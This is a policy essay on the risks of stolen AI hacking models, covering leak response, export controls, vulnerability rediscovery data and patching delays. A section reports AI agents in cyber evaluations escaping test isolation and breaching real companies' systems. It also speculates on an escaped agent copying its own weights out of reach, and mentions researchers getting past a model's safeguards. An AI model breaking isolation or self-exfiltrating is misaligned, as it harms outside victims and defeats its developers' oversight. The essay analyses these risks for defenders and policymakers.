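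Free models catch up with stolen ones too. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the big jumps that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview and, in Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, produced 50 complete exploits to Mythos Preview's 56. On this evidence, a thief who steals the world's best model stays ahead of freely downloadable models for about half a year, or perhaps a little less.

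After that, the stolen weights are hardly worth guarding, but this does little to protect the thief's victims. An old exploit fails on every patched machine, whereas an old model can still write exploits for flaws within its ability. If the model falls too far behind, its user can switch to a newer free one and keep the same harness.

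## What can the owner still do after a leak?

A developer whose best model leaks has perhaps half a year before free models catch up with the stolen copy. Its options in that time depend mainly on whether the thief took the weights or is only using the developer's service.

### Cancelling stolen access

Stolen access is the easiest leak to end because the developer still runs the model and can cut off some or all of its users, which Microsoft could not do with EternalBlue. Anthropic shut contractors out of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

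A developer can also change the safeguards around a model it runs. The June order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. Every user got the new classifier as soon as the model came back, so there was no patch gap.

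The owner's main difficulty is noticing the intruder. In April, a spokesperson said Anthropic was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*), so the company may have learned of the problem from outsiders. Cancelling a key also doesn't recover any exploits or answers the intruder has already saved.

### Deleting copies of stolen weights

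The owner can't disable stolen model weights by cancelling a key. If the thief keeps the weights private, the owner might persuade the police to seize a server that holds them, but the thief may have copies elsewhere.

If somebody publishes the weights, sites such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which could help for a day or two because the files are large. At 100 megabits a second, 1.4 terabytes takes about 31 hours to download, and a person who has only half the files when the host deletes them cannot run the model. But a version compressed to a quarter of that size would take less than eight hours, and people can pass pieces directly to each other over file-sharing networks without a central host. RAND treated the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as permanent.

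The owner may achieve more by pressing companies that rent out computers. Small groups without two dozen suitable chips need somebody to run the model for them, and a reputable cloud company would probably refuse a model it knew to be stolen. Illegal resellers would accept it, but they would have to find the chips.

### Running the model before the thief does

The developer of a stolen model cannot give vendors a list of lost exploits, as the NSA could, but it still has its own copy, usually far more computing power than the thief, and a head start. It can use the model to search widely used software for flaws and report what it finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, although maintainers had fixed only a small part of what it found by late May.

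How well this replaces a list depends on how often two runs of the same model find the same flaws. A model's choices are partly random, so one run may investigate a suspicious line of code that another ignores. There seems to be no public measurement of the overlap on hard targets, but it is probably large on simple flaws. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All the models it tested could also write the one exploit demonstration in the report. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaws were easy, and the models were working on flaws somebody had already found.

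The owner is less likely to find the same hard flaws as a thief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a set of programs has 100 easy flaws, each of which a run finds half the time, and 100 hard ones, each of which a run finds 2% of the time. A thief who makes 20 runs finds almost all the easy flaws and about 33 of the hard ones. The table shows how many of those 133 flaws the owner has not reported after different numbers of defensive runs.

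| Owner's runs | Hard flaws the owner has missed | Thief's flaws that nobody has reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 133 |
| 20 | 67 | 22 |
| 100 | 13 | 4 |
| 200 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

Each run has a 2% chance of finding a particular hard flaw, so the chance that the owner still misses it after n runs is 0.98ⁿ. An owner who matches the thief's effort deals with five sixths of the thief's flaws, but the 22 that remain are all hard ones. Other people are unlikely to find these soon, so they would probably stay useful to the thief the longest. To remove nearly all of them, the owner has to make about ten times as many runs as the thief. A leading laboratory could do that if the thief were a gang with 24 chips, but perhaps not if it were a large state.

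The example assumes that both sides use the model in the same way. A thief who has a better harness or has trained the model further may find flaws that the owner's runs would almost always miss. The owner therefore needs to search with the model's safeguards off and with the best harness it can build.

The owner also needs access to the software it searches. It can download the source code of FreeBSD or FFmpeg, but not the code of a hospital's booking system or a military network. A spy agency that has already stolen such code can have the stolen model search it. For popular open-source software, an early and extensive search may be nearly as good as a list of lost exploits. For private software, a search helps very little unless the software's owner takes part.

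Each public fix also gives a thief with the same model another N-day to exploit. The search for flaws probably still helps, because a flaw with a fix is better than one without, but it helps people who update quickly much more than people who don't.

A developer may never learn that its model was stolen, so it makes sense to start searching for flaws as soon as the model is capable of finding them. Unlike an agency with a stock of exploits, the developer loses very little by reporting a flaw, because its model can look for others.

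### Limits on computing power

A thief needs chips, and governments have some influence over who gets them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out a new export rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Existing rules covered chips sent to such companies, and the new one covers chips they rent in other countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the customer is a US company, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

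The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines the speed and precision of a chip's calculations. An Nvidia H100 counts for just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

| Use | H100 chips | Share of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
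| Running the stolen 1.4-terabyte model | 24 | 3% |
| A search on the scale of AgentFlow's, if it used H100s | 192 | 25% |
| Further training with $1 million of rented chips over two weeks | 1,000 | 132% |

The remote-access rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips abroad to run one stolen model, though it might hinder further training. This is not a serious flaw, since the rule mainly aims to keep such companies from training their own advanced models. But the rule also does not cover criminal groups based in most other countries, or a government that already has its own chips.

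It is too early to see any effect from the rule. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold, and says some of the bureau's claims about older data-centre deals are contestable.

### Spotting an attack from the other end

Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations because the attackers were using its service. When a thief runs stolen weights on private machines, the victims and their security suppliers have to detect the attacks themselves.

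Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC observation that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. They add that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. A company that fixes those weaknesses and monitors its own network is protected against much of what a stolen model would try first.

The NCSC's observation is becoming outdated, though. In March no public model could finish the simulated company attack the NCSC described, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a much harder network every time. The Zero Energy test had no defenders, so it doesn't show whether a real security team would have detected the attack.

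Recognising known attack code should also become less useful. Check Point's rules worked against the Shadow Brokers' tools because many attackers reused the same files, but a model can produce a different version for each victim. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, describes a ransomware attack reported in July 2026 in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds during the operation, without human direction. A signature for the old version might miss the new one. Rewriting the exploit doesn't change what the attacker does once inside, so defenders can still look for behaviour such as trying one password on hundreds of machines or copying out large amounts of data.

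### The June 2026 export order

Governments can also restrict the models. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter ordering it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. The order applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the controls. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep US technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

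The government then loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios, which saw the letter, reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, he withdrew the restrictions on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

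As a result of the episode, Anthropic repaired the weakness that Amazon had found, CAISI tested the fix, and Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its strongest models. According to Axios, the administration believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns until the order arrived. If that is right, the order, though blunt, brought a quick response.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the ban also harmed businesses and government users in allied countries, who lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Some were presumably using them for defence. The two researchers recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. If weaker public models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, as Anthropic found, the worldwide ban on Fable 5 kept very little from attackers.

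Lawyers doubted whether the government had this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export when neither the technology nor the source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the bureau lacks that authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and gets a reply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

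Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could do, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person was unprecedented. That criticism seems fair. A ban limited to a few countries would have been easier to defend, though Anthropic would still have had to check who its users were.

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off, and it would have had no effect on stolen weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. It would have no effect on stolen weights either, because a developer can keep that ability only over the copies it runs.

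In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to GAO, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The department never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, along with the export category for weights. A thief would have ignored the requirement, but it might have given prosecutors another charge against an insider who sold weights abroad.

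### Giving defenders the model

A developer cannot search private software for flaws, but it can let the software's owners do so using its model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to selected partners for defensive work. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still open only to vetted partners in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

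Everyone else gets Fable 5, whose classifiers sort security work by risk. Anthropic blocks malware and sabotage, as well as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's network), exploit development and security checks on industrial control systems. It expects to keep blocking these "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Until then, a small water company's security tester has to get onto a partner list or use a different model.

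Filters also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems in July, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. That kind of investigation is harmless under Anthropic's published categories, but the company says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

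Aspen Digital argues that the US government has put too much effort into restricting models and too little into helping defenders. It says attackers will use open models that nobody monitors. It wants officials to give operators of critical infrastructure models, harnesses and training, because many operators could not judge whether a reported flaw is real.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, and it did not fully exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Keeping those closed models from the public therefore denied most attackers some capability between April and August, but it has denied them much less since GLM-5.3 became free to download. The case for training defenders looks strong regardless of how capable open models are.

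Each new partner with vetted access gives attackers another place to steal a key, and the April intrusion into Mythos Preview came through a vendor. But losing a key is much less serious than losing the weights, and the developer can cancel a stolen key. Governments have also taken an interest in who gets access. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it described such government reviews as unsustainable.

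### When an agent leaves its test environment

A model can attack outsiders even if no one has stolen it. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's disclosure was *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In such a case the weights are still on the developer's computers, so the developer can end the attack by stopping the run, without needing anyone's cooperation or having to find a second copy. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, suspended all its cyber tests that day and had identified its three incidents by the next, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident dated from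 April, so being able to stop a run quickly is of limited use if nobody notices what it is doing.

The developer also has a record of the agent's actions, which a thief would never supply. The developer can use it to tell a victim which machines the agent reached and which passwords it used. The victim still has to change those passwords and remove anything the agent left behind.

Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the common claim that these models went rogue. They blame the people who turned off the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. They also note that any organisation can improve its isolation without owning an advanced model.

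An escaped agent would become as hard to deal with as stolen weights if it copied its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. It would face the same limits on outgoing traffic as a human thief, and the copy would need a couple of dozen chips to run. Once the copy was running, stopping the original would not stop it.

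## Does an abundance of AI-found vulnerabilities make any one leak matter less?

The owner of a stolen model can do little about the thief's copy, but the theft would matter less if the thief gained less from it. Some people expect AI to reduce that gain. If many groups can find flaws in the same software, someone who steals 30 exploits gains little, because they could have found similar flaws themselves. Defenders with the same tools are also more likely to have fixed the flaws that the stolen exploits use.

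Both parts of the argument depend on how often two parties find the same flaw. People disagreed about this long before AI, because it affects whether a government can safely keep flaws secret for spying. In 2014 the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that vulnerabilities are plentiful, so two searchers seldom find the same one. Dan Geer, another security specialist, thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market. In 2017 two groups of researchers published measurements of how often separate parties find the same flaw.

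### Two estimates from 2017

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They could estimate how long 127 of the exploits lasted before someone else found and disclosed the flaw. The average was 6.9 years and the median was about five years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. EternalBlue, which the NSA used for more than five years, was fairly typical.

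They also calculated the share of such a collection that outsiders would discover and disclose over different periods. The share was 5.76% in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little without the period it covers.

Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience exploits lasted about one year on average and three at most. This may reflect the kind of exploits that people sell. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the few exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

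*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of serious flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Rediscovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
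| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These are revised figures. The first version gave rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox that were about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted some reports that Google's own testing system or a single person had made twice.

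### Why the estimates differ

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw that a private group is keeping for attacks, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people who both report flaws find the same one. Exploit developers choose flaws that are useful in an operation and may use different search methods, so the public is less likely to find theirs.

Each method also misses some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only up to that point. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, though two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. Ablon and Bogart could not detect rediscoveries by people who kept them secret.

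The gap between the estimates may be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart calculated the 6.9-year average life by assuming that an exploit's risk of failing is the same every year. That implies about 13% of exploits fail each year, close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. The 5.76% figure is lower, probably because it is a median across years and comes from a larger set that includes exploits whose fate the researchers could not establish.

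By either estimate, if nobody noticed the theft of a set of zero-day exploits, at least 85% of them would probably still have been secret a year later.

Neither group could measure how often two intelligence agencies find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this overlap is the main worry of people who oppose government secrecy.

### Sparse and dense searching

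Until recently, few people had the skill to find software vulnerabilities, so attackers and defenders could each search only a small part of the world's software. The two sides seldom found the same flaws, and attackers could keep using nearly all the ones they found. AI makes it possible for each side to find a large share of all the flaws.

If the two sides search independently, a simple formula gives the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defenders have not:

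attacker's remaining stock = N × a × (1 − d)

N is the number of flaws, a is the share the attacker has found, and d is the share the defenders have found. A similar formula gives the value of a leak. If the leaked flaws are typical, each has a 1 − a chance of being new to the attacker and a 1 − d chance of being unknown to the defenders. The table uses invented numbers, with 1,000 flaws in total, 30 of them leaked.

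| Attacker's share | Defenders' share | Attacker's own stock | Usable flaws that the leak adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5% | 19 | 28 |
| 60% | 75% | 150 | 3 |
| 60% | 95% | 30 | Fewer than 1 |

In the first row, the leak more than doubles the attacker's stock, which is roughly the situation criminals were in when the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools. In the second row, both sides have AI and the defenders are ahead. The leak adds only three flaws, so abundance does make it matter less. But the attacker has 150 flaws even without the leak, about eight times as many as in the first row. To bring the attacker back to 19, the defenders would have to find about 97% of all the flaws.

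More searching can therefore help attackers at first. If both sides find equal shares of the flaws and improve together, the attacker's stock of flaws unknown to the defenders grows until each side has found half. It peaks there at 250 and then shrinks.

The value of a leak also depends on who gets it. Suppose defenders have found 75% of the flaws, but a small gang without a good model has found only 2%. The gang has five usable flaws of its own, and the leak adds about seven.

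A leaked model raises the share of flaws that whoever obtains it can find. If a gang could find 2% of 250 flaws and a leaked model raised that to 60%, its stock would grow from five flaws to 150. If the gang already had a free model that could find 50%, the leaked one would add only 25. So an abundance of flaws makes a leaked set of exploits less valuable, but it does little to devalue a leaked model, which loses value when good free models are available.

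The formula simplifies by treating all flaws as equally useful and equally hard to find, and by counting a flaw as gone as soon as a defender finds it, although a fix may take months to reach users.

### When both sides use similar models

The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently, which is doubtful if they use the same models. In the second row of the table, the attacker has found 600 flaws and the defenders have found 750. The attacker would have no secret flaws if the defenders had found all 600 of the attacker's, and 250 if the two sets overlapped as little as possible.

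There is now good evidence that models tend to find the same bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents found with those that human maintainers had fixed, across 28 types of bug. For the median type, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with another run of the same model as with the humans' list. Different models' findings also overlapped. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine of its runs, compared with 5% for a bug that Luna never found. The comparison covers all sorts of bugs, most of which may be useless to an attacker.

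Models also miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. The best four, including the open-weight GLM-5.3, each found about three in four. The top three together found about nine in ten, but adding more agents hardly helped. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been independent.

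A defender who runs several models should catch most of the flaws that an attacker with similar models finds, and the attacker will probably also struggle to find the ones the defender misses. An attacker therefore gains little by stealing ordinary AI-found flaws.

A single AI search misses many of the vulnerabilities that repeated searches find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten mostly inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. On average, one run found 68% of what the same model found in four runs. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four runs. Four runs by four different models would find about 68, and three cheap models found 70 in twelve runs for $66. When given relevant context, all ten models together found 84. A small software project could afford a $66 search, but it would have to separate the real flaws from the false reports.

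The overlap is much smaller for the hardest flaws, at least when the attacker has a better model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether public models could find six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but in May a thief with Mythos Preview could probably have found many flaws that defenders with public models would have missed.

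Attackers can also search where defenders haven't. Before AI, some focused on code that public records showed nobody had tested automatically. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who write exploits for private use look at a program's most complex parts, which one researcher called "the most annoying". A thief could direct a stolen model at the same parts.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Software maintainers began to notice the overlap in the spring of 2026. Maintainers usually keep a reported flaw secret, under an embargo, while they prepare a fix. In April, Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that he and his colleagues at the software company Red Hat were seeing several independent groups use AI to find the same flaw before an embargo ended. He was replying to a discussion in which Jacob Bachmeyer had argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a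 language model as "already publicly known".

Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. He estimated in May that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. He added that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways (Bagnall, 2026, message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

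Linux maintainers had the same problem on a larger scale. According to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Maintainers spent much of their time telling people that somebody had already fixed their bug. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reports that the project moved AI-found bugs from its private security list to public handling.

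Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression of one project. More people were also searching, which produces more duplicates even if any two searchers are no more likely to find the same flaws. Duplicates are probably most common among flaws that are easy to find. Around the time of Herr and colleagues' study, the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next level down.

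News that a flaw exists can now be enough for someone else to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who used his own AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch. Ablon and Bogart had heard in 2017 that a hint was enough for experienced exploit developers, who were therefore careful about what they said. AI gives many more people this ability. After exploits leak, AI could help defenders find the flaws if they know which products the stolen tools attack but have no copy of the tools, but it would help other attackers with the same information just as much.

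### What zero-days cost

If zero-days had become abundant, their price should have fallen noticeably. Ablon and Bogart thought that labour accounted for little of the price, and that buyers paid mostly because exploits were scarce and very useful. The researchers they studied needed a median of only 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

Exploit prices were apparently still high in May 2026. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) puts the price of a zero-day browser exploit at between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. AgentFlow's computing costs were just under $10,000 for each browser vulnerability it found. The gap is not all profit, because buyers want a reliable exploit that fully escapes the browser's sandbox, and they want exclusive access to it.

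No public price series seems to show what happened after that. In August, d'Antoine (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Half-Day* that the future of the market for offensive tools was one of the most hotly debated topics in the trade, amid prominent stories of a glut.

Price would be an imperfect measure anyway. Herr and colleagues pointed out that when people rediscover flaws more often, each flaw keeps its value for less time, but those that stay secret may become scarcer and more expensive. The price of a simple flaw could therefore fall sharply while the price of a full iPhone attack rose. Someone who stole the iPhone attack would still have something very valuable.

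### How many flaws are left

The argument that abundance makes any one leak matter less depends on there being plenty of flaws to find now, while the hope that defenders will eventually win depends on there not being too many. If the total number of flaws is fixed, every repair leaves fewer for attackers, and a model stolen in 2028 would have far fewer left to find than one stolen in 2026.

One security writer's best guess in 2026 was that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had probably already found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. The writer reasoned that nobody had ever searched most of this code for vulnerabilities, and that severe ones are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. Some kinds are harder to spot, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations and weaknesses in the design of encryption. If the guess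 is right, at most 30% of the severe vulnerabilities are left, so no later model can find as many old ones in that code as Mythos Preview did.

Some older evidence suggested that flaws run out. Before AI tools existed, Andy Ozment found that people were discovering vulnerabilities at a falling rate in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But *Cyber Superstorms* recounts that Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw there. The falling rate may have meant only that people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time.

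The browser evidence also suggests that better models find more security flaws. Claude Opus found 22 in Firefox before Mythos Preview found 271. Anthropic may have searched harder the second time, so the numbers are not a fair comparison of the models. Still, the first search missed many flaws even though it used a good model.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracked a single critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. An early model failed to find it after 25 hours and $350. Models still could not find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for about $4 in September. Xint sells security testing and had an interest in choosing a striking example. Still, any estimate made in April of the flaws left to find would have missed a flaw like this one, because no model could find it yet.

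Closed-source software is another place where AI can find vulnerabilities. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on 12 parts of the Windows kernel in compiled form, without the source code. The best model found 116 distinct bugs, the second best found 56, and three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The amount of code a model inspected made almost no difference to the number of bugs it found, so a defender can't assume a program is free of bugs because a model has read all of it.

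The results favour the view that each generation of models finds flaws that the previous one could not, at least for now. They do not refute the 70% to 80% guess, which was about severe flaws in particular pieces of code. A direct test would be to fix everything Mythos Preview found in a program, then search the patched version with a much stronger model. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

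Some flaws will survive however well defenders search. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that nobody maintains any more. Programmers also keep writing new code. *Cyber Superstorms* suggests that if AI is now clearing a backlog of old flaws, the rate of discovery could later settle at a level that depends on how much new code people write.

### Less to gain from a leak, but more harm overall

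Attacks can do more harm even when a leak adds less to what attackers have. In the earlier table, the leak's contribution fell from 28 flaws to three, while the total number of flaws the attacker could use with the leak rose from 47 to 153. Victims would be worse off in the second case, even though the owner of the leaked exploits could truthfully say that the leak had made little difference.

Exploitation seems to have risen along with discovery. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google found the number of exploitations had almost doubled. British officials saw no matching rise in attacks until later in the autumn, though they may have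 been counting something different. The number of exploitations is also a poor measure of the damage.

*Cyber Superstorms* estimates the harm from the largest cyber emergencies. It lists 15, which occurred about once every two years from 2014 to 2019 and twice a year from 2020 to 2025. Its middle scenario for AI has four to six a year, each costing defenders $1 billion to $10 billion. The essay presents these figures as rough.

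At five emergencies a year, a leak that caused one more would raise the expected total by 20%, whereas at the old rate it would have tripled it. But the extra emergency could easily do more damage than it would have in 2017, because it would hit teams still dealing with the others. In 2021, when companies were rushing to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool, 27% of organisations in one survey said the work had made them less secure in other areas.

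### Should states keep flaws secret?

When a US agency finds a flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh its value for spying against the risk to the public. The chance that somebody else will find the same flaw is central to their decision.

If an agency keeps a flaw secret for five years, there is a 74% chance that nobody else will have disclosed it by then, at Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.76% a year. At 12.7% a year, the chance is about half. If outsiders found a third of such flaws every year, it would be 13%. The one-third figure comes from Samba, where it is not a yearly rate and includes easy flaws, so the 13% only illustrates how quickly secrecy could fail.

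In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of software flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation from the revised version because nobody outside the government knows enough about those flaws.

More frequent rediscovery makes secrecy riskier, and a state with a good model loses little by reporting a flaw, as does an AI developer. But an abundance of flaws can also be a reason for secrecy. Ablon and Bogart note that if attackers can usually find another flaw in the same product, reporting one protects the public only a little. That reasoning holds best when defenders have found few of a program's flaws. Once they have found most of them, each further repair removes a larger share of what attackers have left.

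Repairs also depend on the software maker. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that the government's process works well when the company fixes the flaw urgently and is disappointing otherwise.

Most agencies would be sensible to report flaws that public models can find and keep only those that take something rarer to find, such as stolen source code or unusual mathematical skill. An agency that did this would have fewer flaws to lose. But defenders would be unlikely to have found any of them, so each one that leaked could do about as much damage as a leaked zero-day did before AI.

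## Does faster patching with AI shorten the life of leaked exploits?

A leaked exploit works against a machine until that machine is running a fix for the flaw. Before then, someone has to report the flaw, someone has to confirm the report, and a programmer has to repair the code. The software's maker then has to release the fix, and each owner has to install it. AI has made finding and reporting flaws very fast. It also speeds up repair, especially when a company is working on its own code, but it has not yet done much to speed up installation.

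### 37,966 possible flaws and 629 fixes

In Project Glasswing, companies search their own software with Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But there is no overall count of how many flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's German-language article *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

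Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and pays six security companies to check the findings. OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak, works on open-source projects with the security company Trail of Bits. The table compares the count that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November with the undated totals in OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

| | Anthropic's open-source search | Daybreak's open-source projects |
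| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 680 | 65 |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | 1,885 |
| Flaws that outside companies checked | 6,376 | – |
| Flaws they confirmed | 6,009 | – |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | – |
| Repairs written for maintainers | – | 661 |
| Repairs that maintainers released or accepted | 629 | 458 |

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported and accepted repairs for about 24% of the issues that OpenAI's Daybreak found. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts a repair only once maintainers have released it, while OpenAI counts it once they accept it into their code. Daybreak also covers a tenth as many projects and often supplies a tested repair. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists slightly higher totals, with 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases and 466 accepted repairs.

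Most of the delay comes from confirming flaws. A security company has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report, and Anthropic calls this human work "the rate limiting step". On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the models had added roughly 9,000 candidates, and people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

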